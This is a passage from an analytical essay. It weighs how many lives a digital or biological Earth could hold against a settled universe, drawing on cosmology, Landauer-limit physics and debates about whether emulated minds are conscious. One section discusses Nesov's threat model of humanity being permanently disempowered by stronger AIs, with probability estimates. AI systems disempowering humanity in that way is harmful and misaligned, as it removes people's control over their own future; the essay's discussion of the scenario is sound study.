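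The gap also narrows for anyone who values only a civilization whose parts can stay in touch. According to Ord, the expansion of space will have cut each group of galaxies off from all the others in about 150 billion years. The nearby Virgo cluster has about 1,000 galaxies, compared with 20 billion in the affectable universe, so counting only one such cluster would narrow the gap by about seven orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues agree that expanding far beyond a supercluster (a cluster of galaxy clusters) has little point if value depends on contact. If what matters is whether each life goes well, the gap does not narrow, because contact between galaxies is irrelevant.

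Several of these assumptions can be true at once. Suppose the settlers are all biological, their ships are slow, aliens hold all but a thousandth of the territory, and people get only a trillionth of the rest. The gap then shrinks by 4 + 3 + 3 + 12 = 22 orders of magnitude, but Earth's share is still only about one part in a hundred million.

### Time and cold

Counting only the lives at one time leaves out how long each civilization lasts. The Sun has about five billion years left in the main part of its life. Ord expects new stars to keep forming for 1 to 100 trillion years, and the smallest red dwarfs (dim, slow-burning stars) to shine for trillions of years.

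Newberry gives a digital Earth a million years. For the settled universe his text mentions both 2.5 trillion and 50 trillion years, but his summary uses a trillion, or 10^10 centuries. Counting one life per mind per century, as he does:

Earth: 1.4 × 10^14 minds × 10^4 centuries = 1.4 × 10^18 lives

Reachable universe: 4 × 10^43 minds × 10^10 centuries = 4 × 10^53 lives

Earth's share: 1.4 × 10^18 ÷ 4 × 10^53 ≈ 3.5 × 10^-36

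Earth's share of all lives over time is a million times smaller than its share of minds alive at once. Much of that difference comes from Newberry's cautious assumption about how long a digital society on Earth would last, since it might last as long as its power supply. If it lasted for the Sun's remaining five billion years, it would produce 7 × 10^21 lives, and Earth's share would be about 2 × 10^-32, only 200 times smaller than its share of minds alive at once. The custodian could bring in power from elsewhere after the Sun failed, but humanity would then have more than Earth.

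The settled universe would also fill slowly. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light, travellers would need about 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies they could ever reach. The Sun would have stopped shining normally long before then. A share of 10^-30 therefore compares Earth at its fullest with a universe at its fullest many billions of years later.

Temperature poses a different problem for the cancellation argument because it could make M larger in space than on Earth. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits with the same energy. The background radiation that fills space is at 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), while Earth's surface is near 300.

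300 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 110

Settlers could in principle get about 110 times as many erasures from each joule, which would widen the gap by the same factor. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* calculates that the Sun's whole output, used at the temperature of the background radiation, could power 1.47 × 10^49 erasures a second.

Collecting that full bonus would be hard. The heat a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so a cold computer needs a vast radiator. One reader of that calculation worked out that a sphere around the Sun would need a radius of about 0.15 light-years to stay at 4 kelvin while shedding all the Sun's power. Settlers could accept a smaller gain by running at 30 kelvin, which would give them a tenfold advantage over Earth but require 10,000 times as much radiating surface for each watt. A planet has a fixed surface and can run colder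 only by using less power. Reversible computing changes this comparison because it can avoid most erasures.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization could do far more computation with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool. The background radiation cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A joule used then could erase 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used at today's background temperature. They suggest that advanced aliens may be hard to see because they are saving their energy for this period. They call this strategy aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

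On this account, if an Earth-bound humanity waited and then converted the whole planet's mass into energy, it could do more computing than anyone could do today by burning the entire observable universe. The observable universe contains 6 × 10^52 kilograms by their figures, so the ratio is:

5.9 × 10^24 × 10^30 ÷ 6 × 10^52 ≈ 100

This seems to reverse the gap only because it assumes that people on Earth wait and settlers elsewhere don't. Settlers could wait too, and then the factor of 10^30 cancels out of the comparison, as M does.

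In fact it would not quite cancel, because a planet is a poor radiator. Sandberg and colleagues consider a supercluster whose inhabitants use up all its ordinary matter over 10^33 years, before protons might decay. With a radius of 50 million parsecs (about 160 million light-years), it would run at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin. Their formula can be applied to Earth:

Energy: 5.9 × 10^24 kilograms × (3 × 10^8)² ≈ 5.3 × 10^41 joules

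Power over 10^33 years: 5.3 × 10^41 ÷ 3.2 × 10^40 seconds ≈ 17 watts

Temperature: [17 ÷ (5.1 × 10^14 square metres × 5.67 × 10^-8)]^(1/4) ≈ 0.028 kelvin

Earth would be more than 3,000 times as warm as the supercluster, so each kilogram of its matter could power less than 1/3,000 as many erasures. Spreading Earth's matter into a thin sheet would help, but it would destroy the planet.

Nobody knows whether machines could work anywhere near such temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic supercluster would stop at 10^-8 kelvin, where cooling no longer prevents errors. That would reduce the gain from waiting to a factor of about 270 million. At the lowest possible temperature, a machine would have to pause for about 10^17 years after erasing each bit while the heat escaped.

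*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that there is no need to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of a computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it must go into the background radiation, where getting rid of it takes less energy as the radiation cools. But the universe still contains enormous amounts of matter that could absorb disorder, such as hot bodies near cold ones. An engine running on the temperature difference between two bodies could clear the memory and push the disorder into the cooler body until both reached the same temperature. The number of bits it could erase depends on how far the bodies are from that final state, not on how cold space has become.

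On this view, waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, a civilization that had used up the differences within its own matter could trap some background radiation in a container. An engine could run on the temperature difference between the matter and the trapped radiation, and push the disorder into that radiation. Each container needs matter, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilization an extra reason to take as much territory as possible, including otherwise useless matter. They admit that their model and the one they criticize may both fail, because the usable background radiation may be limited.

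Under their reply, the total amount of possible computing is still very large, but there is no need to wait for it. The effect on Earth's share roughly cancels out, as before, because waiting gives a small territory no special advantage. The settlers still have far more matter to work with.

### What a well-treated humanity would have lost

Vladimir Nesov's 2025 essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a humanity with a small, fixed allotment of resources would have lost nearly everything, even if nobody suffered. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so people could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs. In the very distant future, when energy ran short everywhere, the small allotment would also limit how long people and their civilization could last.

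In the discussion below the essay, Nesov gives humanity about a 2 percent chance of keeping a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of a future badly at odds with what people want. That leaves about a 77 percent chance that humanity survives with only a tiny share of the reachable universe. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) study how people might lose influence gradually, without any seizure of power, and they also class permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

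Nesov argues that haste makes the loss more likely, and that humanity could postpone superintelligence for a thousand years and still have almost the whole universe ahead of it. Ord's figures support this. The volume within reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so a thousand years of delay would put one part in 5 million out of reach, though that is still about 3,000 galaxies. It is less clear whether anyone could keep such a pause in force, but Nesov thinks a humanity able to do so could probably also control the other dangers it creates for itself.

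The best reply to Nesov is that a tiny share can still be an enormous amount. If the 8 billion people alive today divided Earth's sunlight equally, each would have:

1.7 × 10^17 watts ÷ 8 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^7 watts

That is about a million times the power of a human brain. Health, friendship, learning and a very long life might all require much less. People who had these things would be no worse off from day to day if distant galaxies belonged to someone else. One reader of Nesov's essay objects that it treats intelligence as greedy, although many wisdom traditions recommend balance and freedom from want. Another reader answers that greedy minds would outcompete the rest. That may explain who ends up with the galaxies, but it doesn't show that contented people on Earth would lack anything they needed.

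The disagreement is largely about whether value rises in proportion to the number of good lives. If it does, a digital Earth is worth about 3.5 × 10^-30 of a settled universe, so settling for it would lose almost as much as extinction would. Anyone who consistently holds this view should give up a guaranteed digital Earth, with its trillions of happy people, for a gamble with a 10^-29 chance of the whole universe and extinction otherwise. Most people would surely refuse. They might distrust such small probabilities or dislike staking everyone's life on a gamble, but many would refuse because they think the first trillion good lives matter more than the last trillion. On that view, a digital Earth could keep much of the value that was possible.

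That reply works less well against Nesov's point about lifespan. Someone who hoped to live for a trillion years could not do so on Earth, however modest their other wishes, unless people learned to get energy from the planet's own matter or the custodian supplied power after the Sun failed.

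## The view that digital lives on Earth should count for much less, or nothing

Every digital population figure given so far counts one running program as one life. That assumes the program feels something, that a second copy of a mind adds as much as the first, and that people would agree to live this way. Sceptics reject at least one of these assumptions. If digital minds feel nothing, the digital multiplier only measures how many programs the hardware can run, and a planet running trillions of them could contain no experience at all.

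### Whether a digital mind would feel anything

The case for conscious digital minds usually starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does in a system, not on what the system is made of. If functionalism is right, an emulation that does everything a brain does should have the same experiences.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a brain rebuilt in silicon would feel just what the original felt. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Joe one at a time with silicon chips, until his whole brain is silicon. Each chip responds to every signal just as its neuron did, so Joe's behaviour never changes. If the finished brain feels nothing, then Joe's experience either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which is hard to believe, or faded gradually. If it faded,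 then partway through Joe was seeing a murky pink while reporting a bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that Joe could be rational and paying attention, yet so wrong about his own experience and unable ever to notice the mistake, because noticing it would change what his brain did.

Critics have answered this argument in several ways. John Searle imagines that Joe would know he was going blind but would hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. That seems to require thoughts with no counterpart in Joe's brain, since the chips perform the same functions as the neurons they replaced. Bostrom (2006) suggests in *Quantity of experience* that the amount of experience might shrink while its character stayed the same, so Joe would notice nothing. He adds that this weakens the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Eric Schwitzgebel objects that people who doubt that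 silicon can feel have no reason to believe Joe when he says that he still does. Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem", and Downes summarizes it in a blog post.

Mogensen also points out, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, that the conclusion applies only to systems organized like a brain, and that the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to be organized that way. Mogensen's own reply to Chalmers depends on a further assumption about the holistic structure of conscious brain activity, and Mogensen calls this dependence the reply's greatest weakness.

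Joe also ends up with a physical chip for every neuron. Most people on a digital Earth would probably be programs instead, with shared processors calculating in turn what each simulated neuron does next. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) think this difference determines whether they would be conscious.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they think every experience has, such as being unified, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They answer that its parts must affect one another so tightly that any division of the system would lose something. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures what is lost under the division that makes the least difference to how the parts constrain one another's past and future states. The cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness,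 since people who lose most of it don't report that their experience has dimmed. The theory could explain this because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently.

Each transistor in an ordinary computer connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into a great many tiny fragments with very low Φ, whatever software it ran. In their view, a perfect simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing", just as a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend the space around the computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a small demonstration by Findlay and colleagues, in which a 117-unit computer always produces the same output as the simple system it simulates. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the two have fundamentally different causal structures,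 so under IIT they don't count as having the same experience.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Chalmers has questioned why IIT rules out consciousness in ordinary computers. Under IIT, researchers should consider every level of description and keep the one with the highest Φ, and a computer simulating a brain seems to contain the brain's pattern at some level. IIT's supporters answer that a virtual pattern has no causal power of its own. Other critics object that if engineers could swap a conscious mechanism for an unconscious one without changing any outward response, no experiment could show that the mechanism mattered. Supporters reply that each of us can check our own reports against our own experience. Tononi and Koch also accept that a light sensor wired to one bit of memory would have a trace of experience, which many people would take as a reason to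 doubt the theory. They concede that a direct test is hard even to imagine for cases like computers.

IIT doesn't require biology, though. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Engineers could satisfy IIT by building each person a complete physical network instead of running everyone on shared processors, but this would limit a digital Earth's efficiency. Tononi and Koch hold that silent neurons contribute to experience if they can fire, but that disabled ones don't, so engineers could not save power or parts by switching off whatever a mind wasn't using. A brain already keeps its whole network ready on 20 watts, so estimates based on 20 watts per mind could still hold, but much larger multipliers might not.

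Anil Seth's objection is harder to answer by changing the wiring. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on present trends, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or more like living things. O'Connor, in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, gives one reason for this view, which is that some neurons interact directly with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. Seth would presumably doubt that simulating metabolism was enough, because simulating a stomach doesn't digest any food.

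Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers could build them into machines. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in machines that are "in some relevant sense alive". So even on his view, Earth might support more minds than bodies. But if each mind needed an artificial living brain that used as much power as a natural one, the same power might support only about five times as many minds as bodies.

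Expert opinion is more favourable to digital minds than these objections might suggest. Caviola and Saad put the question to their experts in February and March 2025. The median answer gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The experts then rated different kinds of system:

| Could some system of this kind have experiences, in principle? | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
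| Brain simulations | 88% | 81.3% |
| Other designs, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 76.4% |
| Machine learning systems, such as chatbots | 70% | 64.7% |

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, although it was still the most popular position. Their own question was also easy to agree with, because someone could be sure that some possible brain simulation would be conscious and still doubt that the most efficient kind, running on shared processors, would be. For a planet of emulations on ordinary computers, their survey therefore supports a probability of consciousness somewhat below 88 percent, but far above zero.

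### Whether a second copy adds anything

Software is easy to copy, and Hanson's argument for rapid growth depends on this. A digital Earth might therefore contain many copies of the same few people. Caviola and Saad considered telling their experts how to count digital minds but could not find a suitable rule.

Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. The question is whether making the second brain adds any experience to the world, not whether the copies are the same person.

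His main argument for Duplication is that, if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so there would be no objection to it on that account. In an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain would already exist somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Whether your brain produced experience would also depend on whether other brains were ever in the same state. It might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state found nowhere else in space or time, and stop two minutes later.

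Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, a few observers get 3.1 through chance errors. We trust our reading because far more observers see the true value than a false one. If identical experiences merged into one, correct observations would no longer far outnumber false ones.

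The only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was Arnold Zuboff, who imagines surgeons swapping the parts of two identical brains, piece by piece, across an operating table. You never move to the other side at any particular moment, yet you end up there, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the story raises a puzzle about who is who, but there could still be two streams of experience throughout.

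Even if Zuboff were right, few populations would shrink much. Two digital minds stay identical only if they start in the same state and receive the same inputs, as they might in separate copies of one simulated world. Under Unification, a custodian that ran the same happy afternoon a trillion times would have created only one afternoon. But once minds meet different people or read different books, their experiences differ and no longer count as one under Unification, so a trillion copies of one woman living in different towns would still have a trillion sets of experiences.

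Somebody could accept this and still think that near-identical lives add less value than varied ones. Suppose the 8.5 trillion minds in the corrected version of Newberry's estimate were all copies of 1,000 people:

8.5 × 10^12 ÷ 1,000 = 8.5 × 10^9 copies of each person

If each person counted only once, regardless of the number of copies, the digital population would count as 1,000 lives, far fewer than 11 billion biological ones. A gentler rule might count each group of copies as the square root of its size, or about 92,000 lives. The 1,000 groups would then count as 92 million lives, still less than 1 percent of the biological population. On views like these, copying could eliminate the whole advantage of digital lives over biological ones.

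Creating different people would avoid the objection that copies count for less. A new mind should need no more power to run than another copy, so a digital Earth could support just as many people if they were all different. Variety would be at risk mainly if economic competition favoured copying the most productive workers.

Bostrom's account has a stranger consequence, which is that splitting a computer's wires could turn one conscious mind into two. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires, each of which is then split lengthwise. If insulation stops current from crossing between the halves, the computer runs two minds, because each half could go on computing by itself if the other changed. Making the wires thicker without dividing them would not add experience.

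The same reasoning applies to a computer that runs everything three times and takes a majority vote to catch errors. Aaronson asks in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* whether this would create three consciousnesses. On Bostrom's account, there would be only one if the computer voted after every tiny operation, because the three circuits would never be independent for long enough to support separate minds. There would be three if it voted only at the end of a day. Two planets with the same hardware and power could therefore differ threefold in how many lives they held, though nobody living on them could tell.

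Unreliable parts might also reduce how much experience a computer supports. Suppose each component is slightly random but, by luck, a whole run comes out exactly as it should. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to say that experience stops at some precise level of randomness. He proposes instead that the amount of experience falls smoothly as randomness increases, so a machine might support 0.85 of a mind. He thinks Chalmers overlooked this kind of fading. If Bostrom is right, engineers who saved energy by using less reliable chips could shrink the population without changing anything its members would report.

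### A mind that runs backwards

Reversible computers make digital lives harder to count. Such a computer can clear its memory by running its steps in reverse instead of erasing it. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), this "uncomputation" at first doubled the running time, until Charles Bennett showed in 1989 that a little extra memory could make it much faster. If the steps make up a person's thoughts, it is unclear whether running them backwards creates the experience a second time.

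In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, a post to an email discussion list, Corbin (2001) argues that running a mind's computation in reverse also produces experience. The reversed steps are exactly what would happen if time ran the other way, and Corbin sees no privileged direction of time that would make one run real and the other not. On this view, un-experiencing a pleasure would be as pleasant as experiencing it.

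Hal Finney (2001) answered that there is no way to find out what the backward steps of a reversible computation feel like, if anything. One kind of reversible computer moves randomly forwards and backwards, and may cross each stretch of a calculation many times before reaching the end. A mind running on it would remember only its thoughts in order. Those memories would be evidence that the calculation finished, but not of what happened in the mind during the backward steps. In a later message, Finney mentioned a theory that moments which run more often carry more weight. If that were so, a machine that moved back and forth would create more experience per finished thought than one that went straight to the answer.

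Aaronson raises the possibility that a mind computed forwards and then exactly in reverse has no experience at all, since the whole process is a roundabout way of doing nothing. He also explores, without endorsing it, the view that no fully reversible mind is conscious. On this view, a conscious system must take part in the "arrow of time" by constantly amplifying microscopic events into permanent records, as a brain does. Aaronson suggests that nobody could truly kill or torture a fully reversible mind, because its operator could always undo the harm by running the computation backwards.

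One reader replied that if a perfect copy of him held a conversation inside a sealed, reversible simulation, he didn't see how its experience could differ from his own. Aaronson's condition would also exclude a simulated brain whose software is cleanly separated from the physical noise in its hardware, as it is in nearly all ordinary digital computers. Anyone who adopted his view to reject reversible minds would probably have to reject most other digital minds as well.

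Suppose a reversible machine runs one mind for a century and spends half its time running backwards. It produces 100 subjective life-years if both directions count, 50 if only the forward steps count, and none on a view Aaronson explores. The factor of two between the first two counts is small compared with multipliers in the hundreds or thousands. Counting only the forward steps is the sensible convention, since it matches what the mind would remember. Only a count of zero could undermine the case for a digital Earth, and the argument for zero is weaker if the machine clears its working memory but keeps the person's memories, because that doesn't undo the person's life.

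### Whether people would want it

Many people would refuse to be uploaded even if they were sure the upload would be conscious. Aaronson asks whether you would agree to a painless death if somebody emailed a full description of your brain to Mars and built a perfect copy there. Some people answer that this would seem normal to anyone who grew up taking family holidays that way. Others think they would die and a stranger would wake up with their memories. Aaronson explores a view that would give them a physical reason to refuse. Some details of a brain may be impossible to read without damaging it, so the copy would lack any direct causal link to the exact state of the original.

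In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer from gradually replacing the brain's parts. Gradual replacement has no obvious moment of death, so it might persuade people who would reject a scan, though not anyone who thinks silicon can't feel.

A humanity free to choose might therefore stay mostly biological. That would not necessarily keep the digital population small. Suppose 99 percent of 11 billion people refused and the other 110 million uploaded. To fill the corrected estimate of capacity, they would have to multiply by:

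8.5 × 10^12 ÷ 1.1 × 10^8 ≈ 77,000

That takes about 16 doublings, or less than a year and a half if numbers doubled every month as Hanson imagines. Growth might be far slower under a custodian, but the willing minority could still fill the available hardware eventually. They could also create new digital people who had never had bodies, so the question of surviving an upload would not arise. Caviola and Saad's experts mentioned digital children and companions among the reasons people might want to create digital minds.

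The majority could keep numbers low by limiting how much power and land digital minds may use. The experts also suggested motives for such limits, including reluctance to take on obligations to digital minds and dislike of creating a population that mattered more, morally, than humanity. The capacity of 8.5 trillion needs solar panels on only 1 percent of Earth's surface, so a biological majority could set quite strict limits and still be greatly outnumbered. If it allowed no digital minds, the digital multiplier would describe a population that humanity could have created but didn't want. People who value freedom of choice above numbers might not regard that as a loss.

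### How doubt enters the sum

Doubt about digital minds doesn't by itself remove the case for them. Let B be the number of biological lives Earth could support, M the digital multiplier and p the probability that digital minds matter as much as biological ones. If they matter, a digital Earth holds M × B lives that count, and if they don't, it holds none. The expected number is:

p × (M × B) + (1 − p) × 0 = pM × B

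If p is 1 percent and M is 10^8, pM is a million, so somebody who was 99 percent sure that digital minds felt nothing would still expect a million times as many lives that count. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues more generally that digital minds are a big deal "in expectation", whatever the truth about them turns out to be.

A multiplier of 10^8 is much larger than any that brain-like efficiency allows, however. It means 1.1 × 10^18 minds, and dividing all the sunlight that Earth intercepts among them would leave each with about 0.15 watts, less than a hundredth of what a brain uses. Smaller multipliers make the sum more sensitive to doubt:

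| Multiplier | Basis | Expected gain if p = 1% | Value of p at which digital and biological lives tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Equal power, with biological people living on 500 watts each | 0.25 | 4% |
| 770 | Solar panels on 1% of Earth's surface, 20 watts per mind | 7.7 | 0.13% |
| 7,700 | The same area, with no losses in the air or the panels | 77 | 0.013% |
| 10^8 | Hardware far more efficient than a brain | 1,000,000 | 0.000001% |

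A sceptic who uses 1 percent and expects very good farming technology should prefer the biological Earth. At 88 percent, the survey's median for brain simulations, the digital Earth is better in every row of the table.

It would also be a mistake to hold the probability of consciousness, p, fixed as the multiplier, M, rises. The largest multipliers come from hardware that is least like a brain, such as reversible machines or processors shared among many minds, and both IIT and Aaronson's view give reasons to doubt that these designs would be conscious. If a design supported a thousand times as many minds but made each one a thousand times less likely to feel anything, the expected gain would not change.

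The sum is most misleading when digital minds would replace living people. Take M as 770, p as 1 percent and B as 11 billion:

| Plan | If digital minds matter (1%) | If they don't (99%) | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everyone with digital minds | 8.5 trillion | 0 | 85 billion |
| Add digital minds beside the biological population | 8.5 trillion + 11 billion | 11 billion | 96 billion |

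Replacing humans with digital minds has the lower expected total and a 99 percent chance of leaving nobody on Earth who feels anything. If the solar panels are in deserts and take no farmland, adding digital minds alongside humans is better on both counts, and at worst it wastes a lot of electricity.

Replacing living people with digital minds can raise the expected total if the two populations compete for space. Panels over the whole planet could run 850 trillion minds at 20 watts each, or 8.5 trillion expected lives at p = 1 percent, and anyone who cared only about the expected total would accept the risk of an empty world. But even then, keeping living people safe would mean giving up only a fairly small share of the digital minds. If people kept all the land, which is 29 percent of Earth's surface, and panels covered only the oceans, the digital total would fall by 29 percent, though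 the panels would destroy much of the life in the sea.

If the planet were filled with unfeeling emulations, nobody would discover the mistake, because emulations that behaved exactly like people would say they were conscious whether or not they were. Creating more of them wouldn't reduce the risk either. If they all run on the same kind of hardware, probably either all of them feel something or none do, so a 1 percent chance that digital minds matter doesn't mean that 1 percent of them will feel something.

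People could spread the risk of being wrong about consciousness by running some minds on ordinary computers, giving others a physical network of their own to satisfy IIT, and trying to build some that were alive in Seth's sense. This would support fewer minds than using only the most efficient design, but one mistaken theory would be much less likely to leave them all without value.

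## How many minds Earth's energy and waste heat allow

Most of the population figures so far assume that each digital mind runs on 20 watts, like a brain. A computer might need far less power, or far more. Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing, but nobody knows how much computing a human mind takes. Waste heat also limits the number of minds, because too much of it would make a planet's surface too warm for life.

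### Why erasing information gives off heat

A bit is a memory with two possible states, 0 and 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. A single gas molecule in a box divided by a partition can store one bit, with the left half standing for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a machine removes the partition and slides in a piston from the right until the molecule can only be on the left. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work, and the molecule passes that energy to the walls as heat. However gently the machine pushes, this takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693.

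No cleverer mechanism avoids this cost. The basic laws of physics never turn two different situations into exactly the same one, so the difference between an old 0 and an old 1 must survive somewhere. After the erasure it survives in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, and more random motion means more heat. Rolf Landauer formulated the principle in 1961, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). At 300 kelvin, a warm day on Earth, the minimum is:

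1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which could therefore pay for:

1.2 × 10^17 ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 4 × 10^37 erasures a second

This is the upper limit for ordinary computing on a sunlit planet at a comfortable temperature. Reaching it would require computers to use all the sunlight Earth absorbs, including the light that now warms the air and feeds plants. Only computers that avoid erasing information could do more with the same power.

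Real hardware would fall short of the ceiling. A transistor that held a bit with only the minimum energy would keep losing it to thermal motion. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times that energy. Erasing bits more slowly doesn't always help either. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment that counted single electrons in DRAM cells, the kind of memory most computers use. The cells used more energy than the Landauer limit even when the erasure took an effectively infinite time, because they could not start in equilibrium with their surroundings, as reaching the limit requires. They also became less efficient as their error rate fell.

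### How much computing a mind takes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough estimate of the brain's computing needs. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to match its performance, and Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. Another starts with the computation needed for a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this second method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

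A further method starts from the Landauer limit. A brain uses 20 watts at about 310 kelvin, so it can't be erasing more than:

20 ÷ (1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than the number of bits it has the energy to erase in that time. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 operations a second below 10 percent. He thinks 10^15 a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

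These figures are for a machine that performs tasks as well as a human brain does. A whole brain emulation has to reproduce what happens inside a particular brain, which could take much more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the range from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, and say nobody can narrow it yet because nobody knows which biological details matter. An emulation might need to model only the electrical signals between neurons, or it might also need to model hormones, the supporting cells around neurons, or the states of individual proteins.

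The choice of neuron model shows how quickly detail adds up. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming current and fires when it reaches a threshold. By the figures Zanichelli and colleagues collect, it takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For a brain of 86 billion neurons, that is:

86 × 10^9 × (4 to 40) × 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 operations a second

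A model that follows the flow of sodium and potassium through a neuron's membrane takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, which brings the total for a whole brain close to 10^17 operations per second. Dividing each neuron into compartments multiplies that total, and simulating synapses often takes more computation than simulating the neurons they connect. Simulating every atom takes so much computation that Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic even for a single neuron over any useful length of time.

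### The sunlit planet at its ceiling

Suppose Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second is enough. The power it takes depends on how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues offer a guide, because they estimate that a basic circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors. In Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the whole chip has about 148,000 transistors for each such operation in a clock cycle. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a cycle, or about 15,000 here, so 10^4 erasures per operation is a reasonable round figure for ordinary arithmetic:

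10^15 × 10^4 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 0.03 watts per mind

A more optimistic assumption is that a mind needs only 10^15 erasures a second in all:

10^15 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 3 × 10^-6 watts per mind

Dividing the absorbed sunlight by each figure gives:

| Hardware | Watts per mind | Minds at once | Multiple of 11 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 20 | 6 × 10^15 | about 550,000 |
| 10^15 operations a second, each erasing 10^4 bits | 0.03 | 4 × 10^18 | about 400 million |
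| 10^15 erasures a second in all | 0.000003 | 4 × 10^22 | about 4 trillion |

Reaching the last row's total would require computers that erase only one bit per operation, far fewer than any multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe. If reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, the middle row's total falls to between 4 × 10^16 and 4 × 10^17 minds. If panels turned only a fifth of the light into electricity, every total would be a fifth as large.

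More demanding emulations could eliminate the advantage altogether. A digital Earth would hold the same number of people as a biological one if each mind needed:

4 × 10^37 ÷ 1.1 × 10^10 ≈ 4 × 10^27 erasures a second

If emulating a mind took 10^30 bit erasures per second, the top of the range, all of Earth's sunlight could run only 40 million minds. But no brain erases nearly that many bits, so needing that many would suggest that ordinary computers were a poor way to imitate one. Engineers could instead build artificial neurons that physically behaved like real ones, without calculating every detail. That makes 20 watts per mind, about what a human brain uses, a sensible fallback.

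Space is unlikely to run out before energy does. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on the physics of planet-sized computers, puts the brain's power density at 14,300 watts per cubic metre. Hardware that dense would use up all the absorbed sunlight in a layer only 1.6 centimetres thick:

1.2 × 10^17 ÷ 14,300 ÷ (5.1 × 10^14 square metres) ≈ 0.016 metres

### How much heat a living planet can take

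People who want to keep forests and oceans alive can't give every watt to computers. If the power comes from nuclear fuel or another source besides sunlight, it also adds heat that the planet would not otherwise have had to shed. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the resulting warming by setting the energy that arrives at the surface equal to the energy that leaves it:

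(S ÷ 4) × (1 − A) + Q = τσT^4

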